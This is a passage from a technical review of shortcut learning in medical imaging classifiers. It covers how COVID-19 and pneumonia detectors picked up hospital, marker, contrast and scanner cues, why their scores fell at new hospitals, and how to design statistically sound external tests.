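| ECG (PTB-XL) | ECG (LUDB) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds (ICBHI) | Lung sounds, Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes (MIMIC-III) | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

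On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 higher than the external AUC, and the estimate was 0.04 lower. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages. Without that cancellation, the estimate is off by about 0.05 over the eleven rows, and the internal AUC by about 0.17. For the network trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, the estimate matched the external AUC to two decimals.

For the network trained on CheXpert alone, the shuffling-based estimate predicted the AUC at both external collections less accurately than the plain internal AUC did. On MIMIC-CXR, this network's AUC was only 0.02 below its internal score, while the estimate had predicted a drop of 0.07. The largest error was for the ECG network. Its shuffled version scored 0.88, so the method predicted an external AUC of 0.52, close to chance, but the actual AUC was 0.70. One of the two diagnoses in that test was hypertrophy,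 a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the voltage of the recording. Shuffling the time points preserves the voltages, so the method may have counted a real sign of disease as a shortcut. The external set had only 157 patients, so the 0.70 is uncertain (0.62 to 0.79), but even the low end is well above the estimate.

Ong Ly and colleagues checked their assumption by testing the shuffled networks on shuffled external data. The average AUC was 0.52, so almost nothing these networks had learned carried over to the external data. The ECG network was the exception at 0.60, which fits the idea that some of what it had learned was medical.

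### Where the subtraction goes wrong

Even if every cue in the shuffled data is a shortcut, subtracting the shuffled network's AUC may not give the external AUC. In the invented example, a network that reads lungs and also recognises the hospital scored 0.81 internally, and the hospital cue alone scored 0.70. If a shuffled network could identify the hospital perfectly, the estimate would be 0.81 − 0.70 + 0.5 = 0.61, but the AUC at Hospital C was 0.75. The estimate is too low because the formula deducts pairs that the hospital cue ranks correctly, even though the lung reading would also have ranked many of them correctly.

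The error would be larger on the pneumonia data. The joint model scored 0.931 and the hospital alone 0.861, so if a shuffled network recognised the hospital perfectly, the formula would give an estimate of 0.57, whereas Zech and colleagues measured 0.815 at Indiana. Nobody has run the method on those images, and a real shuffled network would probably recognise the hospital less well, which would raise the estimate. The formula works best when the full network relies almost entirely on the shortcut, which may be why its estimates were close on the COVID-19 radiographs and lung sounds.

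Shuffling can also bias the estimate in the other direction. Ong Ly and colleagues note that the shuffled network can't detect a cue that leaves the histogram unchanged. Two hospitals might use laterality markers with equal amounts of metal but different letter shapes, or place the same marker in opposite corners, and the shuffled images would look alike. The method can still catch some visible objects, such as a ruler or ECG leads on a radiograph. These add pixels of a particular brightness, so the histograms differ between groups of patients if the objects appear more often in one group.

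Pixel shuffling probably misses more of the shortcut in fine texture than in markers. The tests by Dack and Dai showed that a network can still name the source collection when whole patches are out of order, but does far worse when every pixel is. On images reduced to the lungs and heart, the network scored 96.13 out of 100 after patch shuffling and 57.81 after pixel shuffling. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes the same contrast for everyday photographs. Pixel shuffling therefore removes much of the site signature in a chest radiograph along with the anatomy, and a network given shuffled pixels cannot detect what was removed. Even so, the estimate was never too high in the six chest X-ray comparisons with MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH. The formula tends to subtract too much, which may have offset the shortcuts that shuffling misses. If so, the good average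 is partly luck.

When researchers know where the disease should appear, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest hiding that area instead of shuffling pixels, for instance covering the lungs before training a pneumonia detector. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* applies this idea to ear photographs, training models on images in which an ellipse covered nearly all of the eardrum, which doctors need to see to diagnose a middle-ear infection. On collections from Chile and Ohio, the models still had internal AUCs above 0.90, but they did poorly on other collections. On a collection from Türkiye, one model's AUC fell from 0.88 with the eardrum in view to 0.53 with it covered, so that collection seems to contain fewer shortcuts. Such a mask leaves markers, borders and texture outside the covered area, so it can reveal cues that pixel shuffling destroys.

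Whatever the researcher does to the images, the estimate also uses no data from the receiving hospital, so it gives the same number for every destination. The network trained on MIMIC-CXR, for example, had an estimate of 0.73 for both CheXpert and NIH. But performance varies by destination. Rafferty and Rajan found that networks trained on NIH or CheXpert transferred best to PadChest, and that networks trained elsewhere often dropped most on CheXpert. They measured those drops by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of a model's alarms are correct and generally fell further than the AUC did. Ong Ly and colleagues tested their estimate only on the AUC.

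As of October 2026, independent researchers do not appear to have published a test of the estimate. The evidence for it is the eleven comparisons its inventors ran, six of which reuse the same three chest X-ray collections.

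## What happened when COVID-19 detectors were tested at new hospitals?

The hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the diagnosis in the pneumonia data, but it was a perfect clue in the data used to train many of the COVID-19 detectors built in 2020.

### Positives from one source, negatives from another

In early 2020, hospitals had released few radiographs of COVID-19 patients. The main public source was a GitHub repository where Cohen and colleagues gathered images from scientific papers, websites and doctors who uploaded their own. For images of uninfected people, most teams used older collections, such as ChestX-ray14 or a set of children's radiographs on Kaggle.

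*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several detectors with very high reported scores. Narin and colleagues, for example, combined 50 images from the GitHub repository with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle and reported 98% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. Their network could have reached that score by telling adults from children.

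If all positives come from source A and all negatives from source B, then

$$P(y=1 \mid s=A) = 1, \qquad P(y=1 \mid s=B) = 0$$

When all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy images from another, a network that detects only the source has an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and on any random test split. The checks that work on the pneumonia data don't work here. Nobody can calculate an AUC within either source, and leaving out one source at a time, as Leinonen and colleagues did with ECGs, would remove all the positives or all the negatives from the training data.

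Mixing more sources did not solve the problem. COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, combined several, and *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) lists some of the features that could reveal an image's source. The COVID-19 images from one source, ActMed, consistently had disk-shaped markers. Images from the Italian radiology society SIRM were 299 pixels square, while those from a North American pneumonia dataset were 1024 pixels square. Most networks need an input size between the two, so the software enlarges the SIRM images and shrinks the pneumonia images, which can leave one group blurrier than the other.

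### Classifying radiographs without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could tell such sources apart with the lungs mostly hidden. They used the GitHub repository, which then held 144 frontal radiographs, along with NIH, CheXpert and the Kaggle children's set. They resized every image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a 300-pixel square in the middle, and trained AlexNet, an older and fairly simple network, to identify which collection each image came from.

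The AUCs for telling two collections apart by the edges of their images ranged from 0.928 to 0.999. If the edges held no clue, they would be about 0.5. The lowest AUC was for the GitHub repository against NIH. All the COVID-19 images came from that repository, so in a dataset built from these two sources, identifying the source is the same task as detecting COVID-19. A detector could therefore reach an AUC of about 0.93 with most of the lungs hidden. Dack and Dai found that images of only the lungs and heart can also reveal the source.

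Maguolo and Nanni also tried to remove the differences by evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions, with a smaller black square. The lowest AUC was still 0.921, but the network correctly identified only 88 of the 144 GitHub images in the first version and 59 after these changes. Its high AUCs came largely from rarely labeling other images as GitHub ones. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the GitHub images had no strong signature of their own because they came from doctors all over the world, while each of the other collections did have one. A network could then treat the absence of a familiar signature as a sign of COVID-19.

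Their second experiment supports this. They trained the network to separate the GitHub images from two of the other collections, then tested it on new GitHub images and a third collection it had never seen. With images from the same doctor kept together, the AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was the children's set. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. These runs appear to have kept the black square, so the low AUCs do not show how well a network would do with the lungs in view. But an AUC of 0.36 means the network usually gave the unfamiliar children's images higher COVID-19 scores than the COVID-19 images. Such a detector could also flag many healthy patients at a new hospital, because their images would be unfamiliar too.

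### The test at new hospitals

Maguolo and Nanni showed that a detector could use an image's source to make its prediction. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built detectors in the usual way and tested them on images from other hospitals. The study was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

They assembled two datasets:

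| Dataset | COVID-19 positive images | COVID-19 negative images |
|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub repository: 408 images, 262 patients | NIH ChestX-ray14: 112,120 images, 30,805 patients |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images, 1,015 patients | PadChest: 96,270 images, 63,939 patients |

Dataset I was built the same way as the early detectors' training data. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because its positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain and the same research team had published both collections. DeGrave and colleagues kept only upright frontal radiographs from the added collections.

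The network was a DenseNet-121 with the same starting point as CheXNet. It had 15 outputs, one for each of the 14 NIH findings and one for COVID-19, but the team scored only the COVID-19 output. They trained the network for 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest COVID-19 AUC on separate validation images from the same dataset. They kept all of a patient's images on the same side of each split.

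The detectors trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means AUC above 0.5, the score from guessing, a near-perfect detector would fall to about 0.75. The internal test had only about 40 positive images, because the team set aside a tenth of the small GitHub repository, but the repeated training runs used different random splits.

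DeGrave and colleagues expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but detectors trained on it also scored highly on their own test images and poorly on Dataset I. Its two image collections, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, were from the same region but still differed. PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the hospitals took the images in different years, so their equipment or methods may have changed in between.

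### Explanations that did not fit

The team tested three other explanations for the drop.

The network's size might have contributed to the performance gap, since some research had linked large networks to spurious correlations. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained an AlexNet from scratch and a logistic regression, which only weights and adds up its inputs. The regression's inputs were 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on photographs. Neither model had a smaller gap.

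The 15 outputs might have hurt the detector, so the team trained a version with a single COVID-19 output. That did not help either.

Differences in labeling were a more serious possible explanation for the gap. Many GitHub images came from publications, which tend to show clear cases, while the BIMCV labels came from laboratory tests, and many infected people have normal-looking lungs. Even a detector that had correctly learned to recognize COVID-19 pneumonia would miss those patients. The team therefore counted a BIMCV image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 on it, but the gap remained.

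DeGrave and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are the best remaining explanation for the lower external scores. They have not ruled out every alternative, because other differences, such as the quality of images copied from publications, could also lower the scores. Their tests on the images themselves are better evidence, because they show the detectors responding to features unrelated to the disease.

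### Markers, borders and shoulders

To see which parts of an image affected the output, the team made saliency maps, which give each pixel an importance score. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the image $x$ with many reference images $x'$ drawn from a set $D$. Here $D$ was the COVID-19-negative training images. The importance of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

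The formula gradually blends the reference image into the real one, with $\alpha$ setting how far the blend has gone. At each stage, it measures how sensitive the output $f$ is to pixel $i$ and multiplies that by how much the pixel differs between the two images. A pixel matters if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the GitHub images. The image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart were important too, although radiologists don't normally look there for COVID-19. These areas probably reflected how patients were positioned and whether the beam entered from the front or the back.

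The team then trained two networks, one to make negative radiographs look positive and the other to do the reverse. The method, CycleGAN, discourages needless changes by requiring that an image converted and then converted back roughly match the original. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the converted images to their new class. This shows that the conversion changed most of what the detectors used, but not how much the lungs and the markers each contributed.

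DeGrave and colleagues tested how laterality markers affect a COVID-19 detector by swapping the markers between one positive and one negative radiograph, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. They measured the change in log odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the predicted odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies them by about a million.

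Replacing any part of an image could change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The team ran a similar check on posture. The shoulders tended to sit at the top edge in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving a negative image's shoulders to the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

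These edits show that an irrelevant detail can reverse a prediction, but they don't show how much of the AUC came from markers and how much from posture or image processing. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance, partly because some shortcuts, such as those linked to a patient's sex, may also work at the new hospital.

### The same drop in CT scans

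Computed tomography (CT) builds a three-dimensional image of the chest from many X-ray slices and shows COVID-19 more clearly than a radiograph does. Detectors for CT also lost accuracy on new data. When Silva and colleagues tested theirs on a different public collection from the one it was trained on, its accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16%. Guessing would give about 50%, since the two classes were roughly equal in size.

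Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) report in *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* that Silva's was the only CT study they found that had tested its model on an independent dataset. In the public collections they examined, positive and negative scans often came from different places. One collection, COVID-CT, consisted of images taken from preprints, with 349 positive images from 216 patients and 463 negative images from 84 patients. Its positive and negative images could differ in compression and resolution.

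CT adds a cue that radiographs don't have. Many collections keep only some slices of each scan, and some of those show mostly heart and little lung. If positive slices come from a different height in the chest than negative ones, a network can separate them by anatomy.

Horry and colleagues trained the same type of network on several collections and tested each trained network on the other collections. The results varied widely, but a network trained on an internally consistent collection could perform well at another site, with F1 scores of up to 86%. The failure that Silva and colleagues measured was therefore not inevitable for CT.

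### How many detectors were tested elsewhere

Few teams ran a test that could have exposed these problems. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers and preprints on COVID-19 imaging models uploaded between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212 and kept 61 that were relevant and well enough documented to assess. The journal version of the review includes 62.

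Of the 61 papers, 47 had only an internal test and 13 reported an external one. In one of the 13, the external dataset included the model's training data, which leaves 12 external tests, or about one paper in five. The share of papers with external tests may have been lower in the whole literature, because the reviewers had already removed 258 of 319 papers for poor documentation. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Their reasons included using children as controls, relying on public collections to which anyone could add images, and testing on few images. Only 6 of the 32 diagnostic models whose data they could count had more than 1,000 test images.

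Other reviews came to similar conclusions. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, from 2020, rated all 66 models it covered at high risk of bias, including models that used no images. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* reports that a later count in the same continuing project rated all 57 studies that used machine learning at high risk too.

Mulrenan, Rhode and Fischer (2022), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found external tests in 7 of 23 studies, six on CT and one on X-ray. All but one of the 23 shared some of their datasets with other studies. The X-ray study with an external test lists 30 outside images: 10 with COVID-19, 10 with other pneumonia and 10 normal. One of the six CT studies lists an outside set of only COVID-19 images, taken from published papers, so it can't show how often the model raises false alarms.

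### Contrast and sharpness

Markers and arrows are visible, so a careful team can remove them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for cues that are part of the image itself, such as contrast (how far apart the light and dark areas are) and sharpness (how crisp the edges look). Both depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software, and both remain after the image is cropped to the lungs. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes doubts about what its models relied on even after cropping.

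Zhang and colleagues built a detector for each cue:

1. They took 46,894 MIMIC-CXR radiographs labelled as having no finding and split them at random into two equal groups.
2. They changed the contrast, or the sharpness, of every image in one group.
3. They trained a network to tell the groups apart. Neither group showed disease, so the network could only learn the change they had made.
4. They checked the network on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where they expected no such difference between infected and uninfected patients. Its AUC should be near 0.5 there, and near 1.0 once they added the difference artificially.

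Five network designs passed both checks. When the team applied the DenseNet version to COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although both had been trained without COVID-19 labels. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, from the University of Wisconsin (UW), BIMCV and a multi-hospital American archive called MIDRC, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

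Zhang and colleagues describe those three as free of the two shortcuts. That is slightly too strong, because they treat any AUC significantly different from 0.5 as evidence of a shortcut, and the contrast detector scored 0.56 on BIMCV (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57). That cue is still far weaker than the one in COVIDx.

The team then trained one COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, which contained about 25,000 radiographs taken between March and October 2020. The infected and uninfected patients in the Henry Ford data came from the same hospitals, and the labels came from PCR tests done within a week of each radiograph.

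| Training data | Internal AUC | UW | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Of these detectors, the one with the highest internal score is close to useless elsewhere. Ong Ly and colleagues had measured a similar drop for their COVID-19 network in Toronto. The scores in the table do not show how much of the COVIDx failure came from contrast and sharpness, because the sources of COVIDx also differ in other ways, including markers and children's images.

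An AUC of 0.78 may be close to the best achievable from radiographs when the labels come from PCR tests and the patients come from the same hospitals. In 2020, Castiglioni and colleagues trained a model on 250 infected and 250 healthy patients from their own data and reached 0.80 on an independent test set. Maguolo and Nanni contrasted this result with the much higher scores reported elsewhere. Tabik and colleagues collected their own dataset in Spain, and their network identified 97% of severe cases and 66% of mild ones but could not learn to recognise infected people without symptoms.

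The Henry Ford design is also close to what DeGrave and Janizek recommended to Physics World, which was for each institution to collect both positive and negative images. Janizek said that better data had made "a very sizable impact". This made a difference with BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues paired its infected patients with PadChest images and found shortcuts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a version of BIMCV with its own uninfected patients and found little sign of the two shortcuts they looked for.

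### Three makes of X-ray machine

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the effect of the hospital from that of the X-ray machine. They used 924 radiographs from two hospitals in Cantabria, Spain. Both hospitals had the same model of Fujifilm machine, and the second also had machines made by Carestream and General Electric (GE). Three radiologists labelled every image, and half of the images in each group showed COVID-19, so a detector could not predict the disease from the hospital or the machine.

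The team trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital and tested it on 94 images from each combination of hospital and machine.

| Test images | What changed | AUC lost, compared with the internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital, Fujifilm | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, GE | Hospital, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

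The response function is how a machine converts detected radiation into grey levels. It is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the GE machine. The network did no better than guessing on the GE images. When the team grouped the test images by the features the network had extracted, the groups matched the three makes of machine, with infected and healthy patients mixed within them. Cropping the images to their centre gave the same result.

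As with the single-hospital models of Zech and colleagues, these drops occurred because the network had never been trained on images like the new ones. A link between hospital and disease can't explain them.

The team also added GE images to the training set while keeping its size at 300, and the AUC on the first hospital's Fujifilm images fell by 0.080. They took this drop, and heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the lungs, as signs that the network had learned spurious relationships. But the new training set had 101 images from the hospital and machine used in the test, down from 300, which could explain the drop without any shortcut.

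Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues propose training a separate model for each type of machine, but their evidence comes from small training sets. The Henry Ford detector was trained on more than 80 times as many images, and its performance fell by at most 0.03 at the three outside collections.

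## What can a test at a new hospital prove, and what can it miss?

The COVIDx detector did so badly at new hospitals that the failure was obvious without careful statistics. Shortcut corrections usually change the AUC by much less, often by a few hundredths, so their effects are harder to detect. Testing only the corrected model at a new hospital can't show whether the correction helped, because the uncorrected model might have scored the same there.

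### Comparing a corrected model with an uncorrected one

A sound comparison has six steps:

1. Before training, choose the held-out hospitals and work out which of their labels match the training labels.
2. Train an uncorrected model, usually with plain ERM, and a corrected one on the same images, with the same network design and equal effort on tuning.
3. Choose every setting, including when to stop training, using images from the training hospitals only.
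4. Train both models several times with different random seeds.
5. Score both models on the same images at each held-out hospital, and report the difference with a confidence interval.
6. Train a reference model on other patients from the held-out hospital, and score it on the same test images.

A test at a new hospital may cover fewer findings because its labels must match those used in training. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a classifier trained on NIH images and tested on CheXpert and on VinDr-CXR, which radiologists labelled by consensus. The researchers dropped hernia because neither outside collection had a matching label, and the CheXpert labels covered only eight of the twelve findings they tested. An AUC averaged over all available findings would therefore cover a different set at each site.

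The seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, such as the order in which the network receives the images. Two training runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, gathered published measurements of this variation, with standard deviations from 0.002 to 0.024. In their simulation, which used 0.01, claims that one method beat another by about 0.01 were likely to be false however large the test set was. A larger test set measures two trained networks more precisely, but it can't show whether another pair of seeds would have reversed their order.

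If each method's results have a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces this to about 0.0045. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger datasets than on the small ones they used for their estimates.

A model's AUC may vary more from one training run to the next at a new hospital than at the training hospital. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a pneumothorax detector on three different samples of 24,000 CheXpert images. Across the three runs, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.006 on CheXpert test images and 0.024 on NIH images. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a team that measured the variation on internal data alone could have badly underestimated the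 variation on external data.

Few teams check whether their improvements could be due to chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. The median improvement in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images. Demonstrating an improvement that small would take at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000. The study estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of ranking the top two methods wrongly.

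The estimate depends on how often two models are right about the same images. The papers rarely reported this, so Christodoulou and colleagues took typical values from other data. A test can detect smaller differences when the two models agree more often, which is a good reason to score the corrected and uncorrected models on the same patients and analyse the scores as pairs.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

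If a team has images from several hospitals, it can use each one as the held-out hospital in turn. It trains on all the others, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every hospital has served as the test site once. For hospital $h$ and $R$ seeds, the effect of a correction is

$$\Delta_h = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big[\text{AUC}_h(\text{corrected}_r) - \text{AUC}_h(\text{ERM}_r)\Big]$$

The team should report $\Delta_h$ for each hospital as well as the average. A confidence interval from resampling the patients at one hospital describes the uncertainty at that hospital only. For a claim about hospitals in general, each hospital counts as roughly one observation, however many images it supplies. In the ECG study by Leinonen and colleagues, for example, the errors of the estimates varied widely across five sources.

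The rounds also differ in how much shortcut there is to correct. Zech and colleagues ran only one such round, with Indiana left out, but their counts let us calculate the size of the shortcut in the other two. The table gives the AUC that a network could reach on each training pool by recognising the hospital alone, calculated from the full datasets.

| Held-out hospital | Training pool | Pneumonia prevalence in the pool | AUC from the hospital alone |
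|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai | 1.2% and 34.2% | 0.86 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai and Indiana | 34.2% and 1.0% | 0.56 |
| Mount Sinai | NIH and Indiana | 1.2% and 1.0% | 0.50 |

With Mount Sinai held out, the two training hospitals have nearly the same prevalence, so telling them apart doesn't help a network predict disease. A correction for the hospital shortcut could not help in that round, and including the round in an average over all three would make a useful correction look weak. With NIH held out, the prevalences differ greatly, but Indiana supplies so few images that knowing the hospital still helps little with prediction.

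### A small gap and a good score

A team that chooses the model with the smallest generalization gap might choose a different model from a team that looks for the highest external score. Zech and colleagues trained one model on pooled data that kept the natural difference in prevalence between hospitals, and another on a smaller cohort with a 5% prevalence at both hospitals, so that the hospital no longer predicted the disease.

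| Training data | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% confidence interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, natural prevalence | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.745 to 0.885) | 0.116 |
| Balanced cohort | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) | 0.007 |

The balanced model has almost no gap, but it ranked Indiana's patients less well than the unbalanced model did. If the scores are accurate, a hospital like Indiana would be better off with the unbalanced model, despite its larger gap.

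The table doesn't show that balancing lowers the external score, because the training sets differed greatly in size. The unbalanced model was trained on 70% of the patients in a dataset of 154,516 images, 15,868 of them labeled as pneumonia. The balanced cohort had only 20,000 patients before the split into training, tuning and test groups, about 1,000 of them with pneumonia at 5% prevalence. The smaller number of cases could explain the whole difference between 0.815 and 0.732. A fair test would compare balanced and unbalanced training on the same number of patients, as Zech and colleagues did with their other engineered cohorts.

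The size of the balanced model's small drop is also uncertain. Its P value was 0.88, but the confidence interval for the model's Indiana score extends down to 0.645, so a real drop of 0.09 would fit the data.

### Shortcuts that also work at the new hospital

Some shortcuts exist at every hospital, and an external test can't expose them because they raise the external score too. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks still worked at new hospitals. The link between patient position and COVID-19 also appeared in both of their datasets. If more men than women test positive at every hospital, a detector that recognises sex has a small advantage everywhere. For example, if 60% of the infected patients and 50% of the others are men, ranking men above women gives an AUC of 0.55 without any information about the lungs.

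Bedside images can provide a similar shortcut, because hospitals everywhere use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia model could learn to give those images higher scores. Such a model might work well at a new hospital but only identify patients whom doctors already know are very ill.

Chest drains provide the clearest measurements. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert-trained detector on 300 pneumothorax images and 300 images with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. They varied how many of the pneumothorax patients had drains and repeated the test with NIH images.

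| Pneumothorax images in the test | AUC on CheXpert (internal) | AUC on NIH (external) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.036 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.066 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.112 |

The detector kept most of its performance on patients with drains, but its performance fell three times as much on patients without them. As a cue, the drain therefore seems to have transferred better to the new hospital than the signs of the disease itself. Patients with drains may have had a larger pneumothorax, which would be easier to see, so the drain may not explain the whole difference.

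The external score also depends on how many test patients had already received treatment. A hospital with a higher share of patients whose pneumothorax had already been drained would report a better AUC for the same detector. But a detector is of little use for a pneumothorax that a doctor has already found.

A good correction can therefore lower a detector's score on an external test. Suppose a correction only stops the detector from using drains, and drains account for the whole difference between the two groups. The detector would then score about 0.655 on every NIH group, and its score on the mixed group would fall by about 0.09. A team that looked only at the mixed score would reject the correction, although patients without drains would get the same readings as before. Reporting separate scores for patients with and without drains prevents this mistake.

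Researchers can only report separate scores if they know which shortcut to look for. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external testing alone may not be enough, and that developers should also examine which parts of the image a model relies on before hospitals use it. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) tests both whether a model focuses on the diseased area and whether it generalises to outside data.

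### When the score changes for other reasons

A model's score can drop on new patients even when the hospital stays the same. Researchers at the University of Chicago trained a COVID-19 detector on radiographs cropped to the lungs, and it reached an AUC of 0.76 on its internal test. On 5,893 other patients from the same institution, with the same image processing, it reached 0.67. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues investigated the drop in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024). Their earlier work had found that it was not explained by age, sex, immunization, disease severity, equipment or the dates of the images.

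The team then suspected that the original split of the data had been lucky. They drew 200 new training and validation sets from the original patients and trained a model on each. On the original test patients, these models averaged an AUC of 0.71, with a maximum of 0.73, so none matched the 0.76. On the newer patients, the average was 0.66. Shenouda and colleagues concluded that a favourable random split may explain the discrepancy.

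A lucky split can explain only part of the difference, because the models still scored 0.05 higher on average on the original test patients. Those test patients were the same in all 200 runs, so the experiment can't show whether they were unusually easy to classify. The team also drew each training set with replacement, so some patients appeared more than once and about 37% did not appear at all. Training on fewer distinct patients could itself have lowered the average from 0.76.

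The Chicago study also shows why a reference model is useful. The team repeated the last stage of training using only the newer patients, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.61 on a held-back fifth of them, lower than the original model's 0.67. The team also continued training the original model on some of the newer patients, which gave an AUC of 0.70, not significantly better than 0.67. Local training gave little or no improvement, so the newer patients may have been harder to classify. The evidence is limited because the model that scored 0.61 was trained on only 3,771 patients, compared with 6,310 for the original. A reference model trained on too few patients will make an imported model look better than it is.

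A model's score can differ between hospitals because their mix of patients differs. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used discharge summaries written before each radiograph to estimate how likely the patient was to have each finding. Models tended to have lower AUCs among patients who were more likely to have the finding. A hospital with many such patients could therefore lower a model's score even if the model used no shortcut.

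External scores can also be higher than internal ones. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one whose AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic. The reviewers suggest that the two groups may have had different rates of progression to cancer. Zech and colleagues suggest that a model trained on noisy labels may also score higher on an outside collection in which a physician has selected clear examples. If a team tests the corrected and uncorrected models on the same patients with the same labels, a change in difficulty does not by itself make the correction look better.

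### Too few patients with the disease

Indiana's 39 pneumonia images are too few for a precise AUC. When healthy images are plentiful, the width of an AUC's confidence interval depends mostly on the number of diseased images and shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. The pooled model's interval at Indiana was ±0.07. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take about twelve times as many pneumonia images, or nearly 480. At Indiana's prevalence, that would require around 47,000 radiographs.

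The same shortage affects the choice of a cut-off. Zech and colleagues required the cut-off to catch at least 95% of Indiana's pneumonia cases, which meant 38 of the 39, because 37 is just under 95%. A single patient can therefore change the cut-off, and with it the share of healthy patients that the model correctly clears.

Image collections with better labels are often smaller. In the CheXpert validation and test sets, groups of three or five radiologists agreed on each label, but the two sets together contain only 720 frontal images. A team could use a larger collection with labels taken from radiology reports, but label errors might then hide or imitate the effect of a correction. Testing on both kinds of collection would help show whether a result comes from the correction or from label errors.

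### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it would stay the same if every output at a new hospital were ten times too low. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients with an output of 0.3 have the disease.

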